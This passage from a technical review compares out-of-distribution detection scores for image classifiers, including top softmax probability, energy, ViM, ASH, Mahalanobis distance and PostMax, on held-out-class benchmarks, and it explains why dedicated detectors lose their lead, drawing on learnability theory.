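Every score except ODIN ties with the top probability in every column. ODIN ties on the hard ImageNet classes and is worse elsewhere, by more than five points on the easy ImageNet classes and the hard birds. Results on cars and aircraft were similar. The other scores stayed within 0.4 points of the top probability, while ODIN was 1.3 to 1.6 points behind on three of the four groups and level on the fourth. Whether the unseen classes are easy or hard again matters far more than which of the tied scores is used.

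The scores do differ on the same ImageNet network when the images to flag show the same classes in a different style. Energy reached 87.0% and the top probability 80.5% on the paintings, tattoos and toys of ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise and blur, energy reached 68.1% and the top probability 64.6%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that scores that use the size of the logits consistently perform best. For these large-scale tests, that conclusion depends on the images with covariate shift. On the unseen ImageNet classes and birds alone, the top probability, the maximum logit and energy all average 80.7%. These results give no reason to prefer energy for detecting only new classes, and someone with that goal may not want a detector that is better at flagging paintings of known classes.

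### ImageNet-OOD

In a larger comparison in 2023, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky applied nine scores to 13 convolutional networks, all trained on the 1,000 known ImageNet classes, and averaged the results. They took each score's settings from its original authors. The unseen classes came from ImageNet-OOD, which they had filtered by hand from the wider ImageNet collection, or from OpenImage-O, a hand-selected set from another source.

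| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, compared with the top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | Tied (+0.9) |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | Tied (+0.7) |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | Tied (+0.1) |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | Tied (0.0) |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | Tied (−0.3) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | Worse (−15.0) |
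| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | Worse (−16.4) |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 76.0% | 59.3% | Worse (−20.5) |

Max-Cosine is the largest cosine between an image's features and the weights of any known class, so it ignores the magnitude of the features. It did best on ImageNet-OOD, but by less than a point.

On OpenImage-O, ASH beat the top probability by 5.5 points and ViM by 4.3. Both leads disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. The two test sets differ in both their classes and their image sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source. But it shows that a detector can gain several points on carefully chosen new classes from elsewhere and nothing on new classes from the same collection as the training images.

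ReAct's result is hard to reconcile with the tie that Wang and colleagues found on ImageNet. One possible reason is that a cap chosen for one network may work badly on others. ReAct's average over 13 networks with fixed settings would then be poor even if it worked well on some of them. The result is still relevant to anyone who plans to use the published settings on a new network.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also made the test harder by replacing the ordinary known images with sketches of the same classes. A good detector of new classes should still rate the sketches as more familiar than photographs of unseen objects. Every detector instead scored below 50%, the AUROC of a random score, so they usually rated the sketch as less familiar than the photograph. The top probability had the highest AUROC at 46.4%, followed by ASH at 41.8%. ViM scored 31.8% and the nearest-neighbour distance 26.3%.

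### Near-OOD tests that mix sources

Dedicated detectors have more success in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods. Each of its near-OOD tests averages the results on two datasets, only one of which comes from the same source as the known data, so they are not strict held-out-class tests. For CIFAR-10, the two datasets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For ImageNet, they are the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and NINCO, a hand-checked set of 5,879 images.

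The table includes temperature scaling without ODIN's change to the input image. The relative Mahalanobis score is the usual distance to the nearest class minus the distance to the average of the whole training set.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 88.0% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| The same with temperature scaling | 88.1% | 80.9% | 83.7% | 77.1% |
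| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 81.1% | 82.9% | 76.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 75.9% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 74.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 58.7% | 61.9% | 55.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8% | 80.2% | 82.6% | 77.0% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 72.1% |

The maximum logit and energy tie with the top probability on all four datasets. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance is worse than the top probability on all four, by about 20 points on three. The relative Mahalanobis distance is better than the top probability on CIFAR-10 and ties with it on the others. With 200 ImageNet classes, no method that leaves training unchanged did better than the top probability with temperature scaling, which is still an uncertainty measure.

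Other detectors scored better than the top probability on one dataset and worse on another. Among the methods that work on an ordinary trained classifier, the nearest-neighbour distance had the best result on CIFAR-10, 2.6 points ahead of the top probability, but it was 4.9 points behind on the full set of ImageNet classes. ASH was almost 13 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points ahead on the full ImageNet.

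ASH's success on ImageNet is the strongest evidence in this benchmark for using a dedicated detector. Its lead grew to 4.7 points when the network was trained with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training image. But when the network was trained with RegMixup, which blends training images differently, ASH scored 4.8 points below the top probability on the 200-class version. The average also doesn't show whether ASH gained on the hard classes from the ImageNet collection or on NINCO. ASH gained nothing on ImageNet-OOD, so the gain more likely came from NINCO, though the two studies used different networks.

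Zhang and colleagues' tuning method may also favour detectors with adjustable settings. They chose the settings using separate unfamiliar images, whose classes did not overlap with the test classes. For the CIFAR tests, however, those images came from 20 classes of TinyImageNet, which also supplies half of the near-OOD result. Using separate images is much fairer than tuning on the test images, as earlier work had done, but a held-out-class test would normally provide no unfamiliar images for tuning.

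### Plankton from one bay

Han, He and colleagues (2025) took every image in the main tests of *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* from DYB-PlanktonNet, a collection from Daya Bay in China. They divided its 92 classes into 54 known ones, 26 unseen plankton classes that resemble them, and 12 classes of bubbles, fragments and other particles. The known classes are abundant or important for monitoring, such as the jellyfish that can clog the water intake of a nuclear power plant. The unseen plankton are rarer or less important, so the split is not random.

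They trained nine kinds of network from scratch, three times each, and tried 22 detection methods on them. The table gives some of the results for the 26 unseen plankton classes. GEN is a generalised form of entropy and, like the top probability, uses only the predicted probabilities.

| Score | Network | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | DenseNet-169 | 96.3% | 23.1% |
| GEN | DenseNet-121 | 95.3% | 25.4% |
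| Top probability with temperature scaling | DenseNet-121 | 94.8% | 31.8% |
| Energy | DenseNet-121 | 94.7% | 23.6% |
| Maximum logit | DenseNet-121 | 94.7% | 23.9% |
| Top softmax probability | DenseNet-121 | 94.4% | 35.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | DenseNet-169 | 93.4% | 44.6% |
| ASH | DenseNet-121 | 91.9% | 38.2% |

Only one of the 21 alternatives to the top probability, ViM, was better by more than a point. Twelve tied with the top probability and eight were worse. ViM beat it by 1.9 points on the unseen plankton and by 4.0 points on bubbles and particles.

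Han and colleagues report each method on the network where it did best, so many of the small gaps are between results from different networks. This is less of a problem for ViM, whose reported result comes from DenseNet-169. The top probability did best on DenseNet-121, so it cannot have done better on DenseNet-169, and ViM's lead there must be at least as large as the one in the table. However, choosing networks by their test results makes every method look better, and ViM's lead may be smaller on networks that suit it less.

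This is good evidence that a dedicated detector can beat the top probability on new classes from the same source, but it comes from one split of one dataset. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, ViM scored four to five points below the top probability on three of the four near-OOD tests.

### How much a one-point gap means

Retraining a network on the same classes changes its AUROC slightly, and choosing different known classes can change it a lot, so both affect these comparisons.

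Zhang and colleagues measured how much the scores' results varied over three training runs. The standard deviation for the top probability was 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 points on the 200 ImageNet classes. For ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, it was 1.9 and 2.4 points on CIFAR-10. For the more stable scores, retraining alone would rarely produce a gap of half a point.

The choice of classes is a larger source of uncertainty. Neal and colleagues found a standard deviation of 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 in 2018, which gives an average over five splits a standard error of 3.8 ÷ √5, or about 1.7 points. If two methods with this spread were each tested on their own random splits, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 2.4 points, so a one-point gap would be very weak evidence that one method is better.

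Using the same splits for both methods removes much of this uncertainty. Suppose one score gets 86%, 90% and 94% on three splits and another gets 87%, 91% and 95%. Each varies by eight points, but the second is always one point ahead. To compare the scores, readers need the spread of these differences, but Wang and colleagues publish neither that nor each score's standard deviation.

Their other experiments are a partial substitute. The maximum logit beat the top probability by 0.6 to 2.0 points in all eight comparisons, which tested ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, mixup and reciprocal points, each on held-out classes from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The comparisons are not independent, because they use the same two datasets, but if the lead were due to chance, it would probably have reversed at least once.

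The maximum logit seems to outperform the top probability on some small-image datasets, but not in general. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, it was 0.8 points ahead on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 points behind on the 200 ImageNet classes. Both gaps are several times larger than the variation from retraining.

### Large networks and what they saw in pre-training

Extensive pre-training may already have included the supposedly unseen classes. Most of the comparisons above avoid this problem. The small networks of Wang and colleagues and the plankton networks were trained from scratch, and the 13 networks in the ImageNet-OOD comparison were trained only on the known ImageNet classes.

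The problem is most serious for vision-language models such as CLIP. If a researcher fits CLIP to the six CIFAR-10 animals and holds out trucks, CLIP has almost certainly trained on many images of trucks with the word "truck" in their captions, so holding them out only removes them from the list of possible answers. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat CLIP and DINOv2, an image model with similarly broad pre-training, as exceptions to their rule that a classifier should train only on known data.

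A model pre-trained on images of trucks may detect trucks well as an unseen class, because its features already separate them from animals. This is useful if the system will be used only on things that were common in its pre-training data, but it is weak evidence that the model would detect a newly discovered species or a new kind of defect. Researchers could measure the effect of pre-training on trucks directly by pre-training two copies of a model, one with trucks and one without, and giving both the same test.

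Wang and colleagues included CLIP in one comparison of how performance on foreign datasets relates to performance on open-set tests. They tested it without further training, with the whole model fine-tuned, and with only a new final layer trained. Only the last version followed the same trend as the ordinary networks. This suggests that results from small networks may not carry over to vision-language models, but it does not show whether earlier exposure to the unseen classes is the reason.

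Outlier exposure can also introduce unseen classes into the training data. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes in the extra training images also appeared among the OOD test images, which turned part of the test into ordinary supervised classification. To choose extra training images for the new CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in TinyImageNet and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR classes.

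Large networks don't always have this kind of leakage. *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024) tested two modern networks, Hiera-H and ConvNeXtV2-H, trained on the 1,000 known ImageNet classes and no additional data. The unseen classes came from the easy and hard groups of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

| Score | Easy, Hiera-H | Easy, ConvNeXtV2-H | Hard, Hiera-H | Hard, ConvNeXtV2-H |
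|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 79% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Maximum logit | 72% | 75% | 68% | 70% |
| NNGuide | 80% | 78% | 68% | 67% |
| SCALE | 65% | 72% | 62% | 67% |
| PostMax | 86% | 85% | 77% | 76% |

The maximum logit tied with the top probability on ResNet-50 but is 4 to 7 points worse here. NNGuide and SCALE are dedicated OOD detectors that were at the top of the OpenOOD ranking for ImageNet at the time. SCALE is worse than the top probability in every column, and NNGuide is about as good on the easy classes and clearly worse on the hard ones.

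PostMax is better in all four columns, by 2 to 7 points. It divides the largest logit by the overall size of the features, then converts the result into a probability with a curve fitted to the training images. The curve always rises, so it cannot reverse the order of two images, and the improvement in AUROC must come from the division. These results come from the paper that proposed PostMax, and results from other groups would make the case stronger. Even so, PostMax is a clear exception to the claim that no score beats the top probability on new classes from the same dataset.

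### Setting a threshold without the unseen classes

Two scores with almost the same AUROC can make different errors at a single threshold, so the better one depends on which kind of error the user most wants to avoid. On the plankton images with DenseNet-121, energy had an AUROC of 94.7% and the temperature-scaled top probability 94.8%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, energy also accepted 23.6% of the unseen ones and the top probability 31.8%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unseen images, energy wrongly rejected 21.5% of the known ones and the top probability 18.7%.

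Setting the first of those thresholds requires no unseen images, but it also doesn't show how many of them the system will accept. Cruz and colleagues found that, at this threshold, scoring images by Hiera-H's top probability led to accepting 37% of wildlife photographs from the iNaturalist website and 73% of images from the hard ImageNet classes. A user who had tested the system only on the wildlife photographs would have badly underestimated how many of the ImageNet images it would accept.

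Cruz and colleagues therefore propose choosing the threshold on one set of unseen classes and measuring accuracy on another. For a threshold θ, they compute

accuracy(θ) = α × share of known images accepted and labelled correctly + (1 − α) × share of unseen images rejected

where α is the weight given to known images. In most of their experiments, it equals the proportion of known images in the test. They pick the θ with the highest accuracy on known validation images and a stand-in set of unseen classes, then keep it fixed for the final test.

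In the main experiment, the stand-ins were a fifth of the images from the hard ImageNet classes. PostMax had the highest final accuracy on all seven test sets with both networks, but its lead was sometimes much smaller in accuracy than in AUROC. On NINCO with Hiera-H, its AUROC was four points higher than that of the top probability (87% against 83%), but its accuracy was only 0.1 points higher (74.0% against 73.9%).

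They then reversed the difficulty, choosing the threshold on easy classes and testing on hard ones. This is the more worrying case in practice, because new classes may resemble the known ones more closely than the stand-ins did. The two measures now disagreed about which score was better:

| Score | AUROC, Hiera-H | Accuracy, Hiera-H | AUROC, ConvNeXtV2-H | Accuracy, ConvNeXtV2-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
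| Top softmax probability | 73% | 67.3% | 74% | 67.2% |
| PostMax | 77% | 63.4% | 76% | 64.7% |

PostMax still ranked the images better, but the threshold chosen for it worked less well on the new classes. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the hard classes are more a fine-grained classification problem than a typical open-set one. But someone whose unseen classes are new bird species or car models faces that fine-grained problem.

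The proportion of unseen images changed along with the difficulty of the classes. The threshold came from 50,000 known and 50,000 unseen images, while the final test had about 10,000 known and 49,000 unseen ones. If α follows these numbers, a system that rejected every image would be right about 83% of the time, well above both scores. A threshold tuned for equal numbers of known and unseen images was too lenient for this test, and part of the top probability's advantage may be that its threshold happened to reject more images.

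## Why dedicated detectors lose their advantage

Some dedicated OOD detectors lead the top softmax probability by several points on foreign datasets, then tie with it or fall behind on new classes from the same source. Four explanations have support from experiments, and more than one could be true:

1. Detectors respond more strongly to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and foreign datasets contain both.
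2. The classifier has not learned the features that distinguish the new class, so no score computed from its features can detect it.
3. Detectors that measure distances also count differences that have nothing to do with the new class.
4. Tuning and outlier exposure prepare a detector for particular outliers, which new classes from the same dataset may not resemble.

A good explanation has to show why the gap between scores changes. A factor that made new classes equally hard to detect with every score would lower all the results without reducing the dedicated detectors' lead.

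### Stronger responses to covariate shift than to new classes

ImageNet-R's paintings and toys could be easier to flag than the new objects in ImageNet-OOD simply because they look less like the training photographs. To compare images at equal visual distance, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured how far each image was from the nearest training image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on a different collection of photographs. They divided each test set into 100 groups of images with similar distances. They then scored the images with a ResNet-50 classifier and computed each group's AUROC against ordinary images of known classes.

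For each score and test set, they fitted a line, AUROC = a + b × distance, where a is the part of the result that distance does not explain. For energy, the 95% confidence interval for a ran from 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and from 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for the two test sets also did not overlap for ViM and ReAct, but they did for the top softmax probability. Energy, ViM and ReAct therefore seem to flag a painting of a known object more readily than a photograph of a new one at the same measured distance.

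This depends on how well the separate network measures distance. Such networks learn partly by matching cropped and recoloured copies of the same photograph, so they may underestimate the difference between a photograph and a painting. The value of a also describes images at a distance of zero, so it gives the gap at realistic distances only if the two lines are roughly parallel.

Another of their measurements avoids both problems. They set each score's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many correctly classified images of known classes the same threshold rejected.

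| Score | Ordinary photographs | Noise, blur and weather (ImageNet-C) | Paintings and toys (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the first three scores reject about the same share of correctly classified images. On paintings and toys, the energy score rejects 61% of correctly classified images, while the top probability rejects 42%. The extra rejections don't help someone who only wants to find new classes.

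The main objection to this explanation is that the top probability is also sensitive to covariate shift, so it differs from dedicated detectors only in degree. When ImageNet-R supplied the known images and ImageNet-OOD the unseen ones, the top probability's AUROC was 48.0%, below 50% as it was with sketches. Energy and ViM were more sensitive, at 38.9% and 35.9%, but ASH was only slightly more sensitive, at 46.2%.

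A dedicated detector's score can fall a long way even when the image's style, class and predicted label stay the same. Top probability, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked a photograph of an ostrich above 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, and its top probability ranked it above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. Energy now ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. One chosen picture cannot show how common such drops are.

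The researchers also applied seven detection methods to five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. They argue that an untrained network has no known classes, so the AUROC should be about 50% on any test set. The AUROC was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but above 50% on heavily blurred images and below 50% on heavily noisy ones. The methods can therefore respond to image quality even when the network is untrained.

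However, the untrained networks also tended to rate ImageNet-R as familiar, whereas trained ones rate it as unfamiliar, so a bias that exists before training can't explain why trained networks so readily flag paintings as unfamiliar. The ImageNet-OOD result may be more useful, because it suggests that simple image statistics barely distinguish its new classes from the known ones, much as colour statistics barely distinguished held-out CIFAR-10 classes.

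To find out what the detectors respond to, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky examined the pictures that ViM or ASH rated as much less familiar than the top probability did. ViM tended to flag pictures that resemble textures, and ASH tended to flag pictures that contain text. Both detectors lead on OpenImage-O, whose pictures looked less like the training photographs than those in ImageNet-OOD. OpenMax, which comes from open-set research, shows the same pattern. On one ResNet-50, it beat the top probability by 3.4 points on OpenImage-O but by only 1.0 point on ImageNet-OOD.

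One possible explanation is the early-layer difference that Wang and colleagues found for street numbers but not for held-out classes. In later layers, however, the network's responses to street numbers became more similar to its responses to known images. Energy, ReAct and ViM use only the last features or the logits, so an early difference helps them only if enough of it remains at the end of the network. The layer analysis shows that foreign images provide an easy signal, but it doesn't show that these detectors use it.

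Sensitivity to covariate shift can explain why ViM and ASH lose their lead on ImageNet-OOD, but not why Mahalanobis distance does so badly there, since that method was already well behind the top probability on OpenImage-O.

### Features that the classifier never learned

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aircraft, cats and trucks), and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they tested it with dogs as an unseen class, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a plot of the two directions in which the features varied most, the dog images overlapped almost entirely with the cat images.

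This is expected, because a model trained to tell cats from aircraft and trucks can do so by fur, eyes or legs alone, and dogs have these too.

The AUROC alone does not prove that the features lacked information about dogs. Two directions are a small part of a ResNet-18's 512-dimensional feature space, and Mahalanobis distance may have missed a difference in the others. A better test would measure how well any method could separate known from unseen images using the same features.

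Li and colleagues estimated this with what they call an oracle, a classifier that learns from labelled examples of both groups. For features f₁ to f_n, it computes a weighted sum:

oracle score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_n f_n

The oracle is trained to separate known images from unseen ones and tested on new images from the same two groups. A real detector has no labelled unseen images to train on, so if even the oracle confuses the two groups, a detector that uses the same features is unlikely to do better. Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall, 100% minus its AUROC, irreducible error.

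Oracles were trained on the features of two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on the known ImageNet classes. Even with labelled examples, the oracles could not cleanly separate images of known classes from images in harder test sets such as ImageNet-OOD.

This kind of oracle limits only scores that are weighted sums of the features. Suppose there is one feature, with a value of −1 or 1 for known images and 0 for unseen ones. Every weighted sum then has an AUROC of 50%, but the distance from zero separates the two groups perfectly. Mahalanobis distance is not a weighted sum, so it could beat the oracle, but all six ordinary scores tested, including Mahalanobis distance and ViM, always stayed below it. The oracle is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well any score could detect unseen classes from these features. Detection would be strictly impossible only if known and unseen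 images had identical features.

The more serious objection is that the same limit applies to the top probability, because the final layer computes the logits from the same features. Missing features can explain why new classes are hard to detect and why detectors can improve little on the top probability, but not why some detectors do worse.

The limit also depends on what the network has learned. Across twelve models of different sizes, Li and colleagues found that larger models with broader pre-training had less irreducible error, although the improvement was slow. The largest, a vision transformer with DINOv2 pre-training, still had more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The dog experiment is therefore an extreme case, because it had only three known classes. A network that has to distinguish a thousand classes, including many dog breeds, needs much more detailed features.

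Pre-training on the new classes has a more sudden effect. In a comparison of 54 models, the top probability's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, though their accuracy on known classes was close to that of other strong networks. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on the supposedly new classes. The jump fits the idea that missing features limit detection.

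### Distances that count irrelevant features

A network may have learned a feature that distinguishes the new class from the known ones, but also hundreds of features that do not. A distance computed over all of them can then hide the difference in the useful feature.

Suppose the features of known images vary independently around an average, each with a standard deviation of 1. Images of an unseen class vary in the same way, except with one feature shifted by 3. The Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary distance from the average. If it uses only the shifted feature, the AUROC is about 97%. If it also uses 511 irrelevant features, the average squared distance is 512 for known images and 521 for unseen ones. This difference of 9 is small compared with the standard deviation of the squared distances within each group, which is about 32, so the AUROC falls to about 58%.

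If the useful feature had a larger shift of 10, the average squared distance of unseen images would be 612, and the AUROC would be about 98% despite the irrelevant features. Distances can therefore work well for very unusual images and still fail for a new class that differs from the known ones in a few features.

Li and colleagues tested this on real networks. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most, to the known and unseen images together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This improved its results by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle, so most of the avoidable error there came from irrelevant directions.

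The best directions did not transfer to other test sets. With the smaller vision transformer, 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of its new classes but considerably worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's wildlife photographs. A developer who does not know what the unseen images will look like therefore cannot choose the directions in advance.

Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to reduce the problem using only known images. On ImageNet-OOD, they outperformed ordinary Mahalanobis distance for the ResNets, but performed about the same or worse for the vision transformers. Li and colleagues also added the normalised Mahalanobis score to the top probability. This helped some models detect textures, but had no clear advantage over either score alone on ImageNet-OOD.

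Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to deviations in directions where known images vary least. This can put too much weight on the wrong directions, even when the method describes the known features accurately. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured variances of a ResNet-50's features with equal ones. This described the known images less accurately, but AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

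Li and colleagues chose the directions using the unseen images and the AUROC itself, so the gain of more than 10 points shows how much a perfect choice could help, and a realistic method would gain less. The experiment also concerns Mahalanobis distance, which was already one of the weakest scores on ImageNet-OOD. Irrelevant directions convincingly explain its poor results there and plausibly explain those of nearest-neighbour distance. This explanation applies less to energy and ASH, which use the final layer's weights rather than distances from the training images.

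### Tuning and outlier exposure for expected outliers

Wang and colleagues averaged the results of ODIN and ReAct over five choices of settings and found both methods unstable. The best cap for ReAct also varied across test sets.

Bad settings can't be the general explanation, because energy and the maximum logit also lost their lead on ImageNet-OOD, although neither needs tuning.

Training on outliers makes the dependence on particular images easier to see. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class, "OOD", made up of pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The network later put bottles and cans in the OOD class, since they resemble cups, but did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

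Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain on the extra images, without adding a third class. Wang and colleagues tried two collections of extra images: 300,000 random images and YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million photographs from Flickr. The table gives the AUROC of the top softmax probability with ResNet-18.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure, random images | Outlier exposure, YFCC-15M |
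|---|---|---|---|
| Six foreign datasets, average | 93.4% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | 91.8% | 96.3% | 90.2% |
| Held-out TinyImageNet classes | 79.8% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

Outlier exposure with the random images detected foreign datasets nearly perfectly and improved detection of held-out CIFAR-10 classes by 4.5 points, a large gain for a held-out-class test. On TinyImageNet, however, the same method was 1.1 points worse than ordinary training.

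With YFCC-15M, almost all of the improvement on foreign datasets remained, but the gain on held-out CIFAR-10 classes disappeared. A better classifier may explain the 0.7-point improvement on TinyImageNet, since closed-set accuracy was 87.3% with YFCC-15M images and 83.4% with ordinary training.

Results were much worse on the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, scored images by their maximum logit, and took the extra images from YFCC-15M or Places, a collection of scene photographs. Their printed averages for the two outlier-exposure networks do not match the individual results, so the table gives each result separately.

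| Unseen classes | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure, Places | Outlier exposure, YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet, hard | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Birds, easy | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Birds, hard | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Cars, easy | 94.0% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Cars, hard | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft, easy | 90.7% | 88.4% | 74.2% |
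| Aircraft, hard | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

Training a network to be uncertain about scenes from Places helped a little on ImageNet and hurt everywhere else. Using miscellaneous photographs from YFCC-15M hurt in every case, by up to 16 points on aircraft. Such training does not necessarily teach a network anything about the difference between two versions of an Airbus.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely the extra images resemble the test images. They measured this by taking each OOD image's K nearest neighbours among the extra images and averaging the distances between their features:

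average distance = (sum of distances from each OOD image to its K nearest extra images) ÷ (K × number of OOD images)

Detection was worse when this distance was larger, and a second distance measure gave the same trend. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the nearest neighbours of textures and scenes came from the extra images, but in the ImageNet tests, the nearest neighbours often came from the known images.

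This correlation covers only a few combinations of datasets, and resemblance may not be the only cause. If the random images included any of the held-out classes, part of the gain on CIFAR-10 would be leakage. But YFCC-15M almost certainly contains cats, dogs and trucks and produced no such gain, so including those classes in a large collection is evidently not enough to produce one.

Outlier exposure can also damage the classifier, which would worsen detection regardless of what the extra images show. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with extra images from 597 ImageNet classes. The extra images improved detection on most of the other datasets they tested, but not on handwritten digits. They also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and reduced it by more than 10% on images of the same classes that came from other sources or had added corruption.

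### What is guaranteed when known and unseen data are not separated

None of these experiments can rule out a better detector. Learnability theory asks what any detector could guarantee if it learns from known examples alone. Let α be the share of test examples that come from unseen classes. The risk of a detector is the share of all test examples that it gets wrong:

risk = (1 − α) × share of known examples rejected + α × share of unseen examples accepted

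OOD detection is learnable for a range of problems if some training procedure, given enough known examples, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk with high probability. The same procedure must work for every problem in the range.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that this is impossible if the range includes all distributions, because known and unseen data may then overlap. Suppose half of the test images are unseen and a fifth of the known images have features in some region A. If every unseen image falls in A, rejecting everything in A gets 10% of all test images wrong, and accepting it gets 50% wrong. If no unseen image falls in A, rejecting everything in A still gets 10% wrong, but accepting it gets none wrong. The training images are the same in both cases, so no number of them can determine which rule a detector should use.

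*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is not always learnable, even when no example can belong to both a known and an unseen class. Examples from unseen classes can lie arbitrarily close to known ones, and any finite training set leaves gaps. If a detector accepts examples that fall in these gaps, it may accept some from unseen classes, but if it rejects them, it may reject new examples of known classes.

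No procedure can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) for all such problems. If one test example in ten comes from an unseen class, this bound is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. Accepting everything has a risk of 10%, so the best possible guarantee is at most one percentage point better than using no detector.

Restricting the detector to simple rules does not solve the problem either. The VC dimension measures how flexible a set of rules is, and in ordinary classification a finite VC dimension guarantees that learning is possible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* proves that this guarantee does not carry over to out-of-distribution detection, even without overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses a set of rules with a VC dimension of only 1.

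Positive results need further assumptions. The simplest is a gap, in which every example from an unseen class is more than some distance τ from every possible example of a known class, and the developer knows τ. A detector that accepts everything within τ of a training example will then never accept an example from an unseen class, and with enough training examples it will accept nearly all examples from known classes.

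Detection can also be learnable without a fixed gap if the density f of the known data, which describes how common examples are at each point, changes smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, which limits how fast f can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C × (distance between x and y)^γ

Suppose C and γ are both 1 and the density at a known point is 0.2. The density of known data is zero at every possible unseen point, so the nearest unseen point must be at least 0.2 away from the known point. A detector can estimate the density and accept only points where the estimate is high enough. Known examples close to the boundary are rare, so rejecting them causes few errors.

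Another possible assumption is that the known data fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The detector can then accept everything between its training examples. In two or more dimensions, this can fail if most known examples lie exactly on the boundary, such as the edge of a disc, because lines between points on the edge pass through the interior and miss the rest of the edge. Requiring the known data to have a density rules this out, because the boundary then has probability zero.

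The table summarises Garov and Chaudhuri's results for known and unseen data that do not overlap. Even where detection is learnable, the number of examples needed may depend on the unknown distribution, so the last column shows whether a single number of examples is enough for every problem in the range.

| Additional assumption | Learnable? | Can one number of examples suffice for every problem? |
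|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known width | Yes | Yes, if the known data lie within a region of limited size |
| Smooth density of the known or the unseen data | Yes | Yes, with the same condition |
| Convex known region, two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Convex known region and a density | Yes | No |

These are worst-case results, and real images may be much easier. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice partly because the usual benchmarks have helpful properties such as a gap. The theory also does not rank the scores, so it cannot show whether energy or the top probability is better for a particular set of held-out classes.

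It does show that a developer would have to defend the assumption that the known and unseen classes are separate. A gap between photographs of animals and pictures of street numbers is plausible, but a developer cannot measure its width from the animal photographs alone. Photographs of cats and dogs may never overlap, since each shows one animal or the other. But a detector that uses a network's features needs the features to be separate too, and in Li and colleagues' three-class network the features of cats and dogs largely overlapped.

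## What label uncertainty can and cannot reveal about a new class

An uncertainty measure can flag a new class only if the classifier spreads its probability over several known classes. One reason to expect this is that a new class often shares some features with one known class and some with another, so the evidence splits between them and neither gets a very high probability. However, this happens for only some new classes.

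### Mules and wolves

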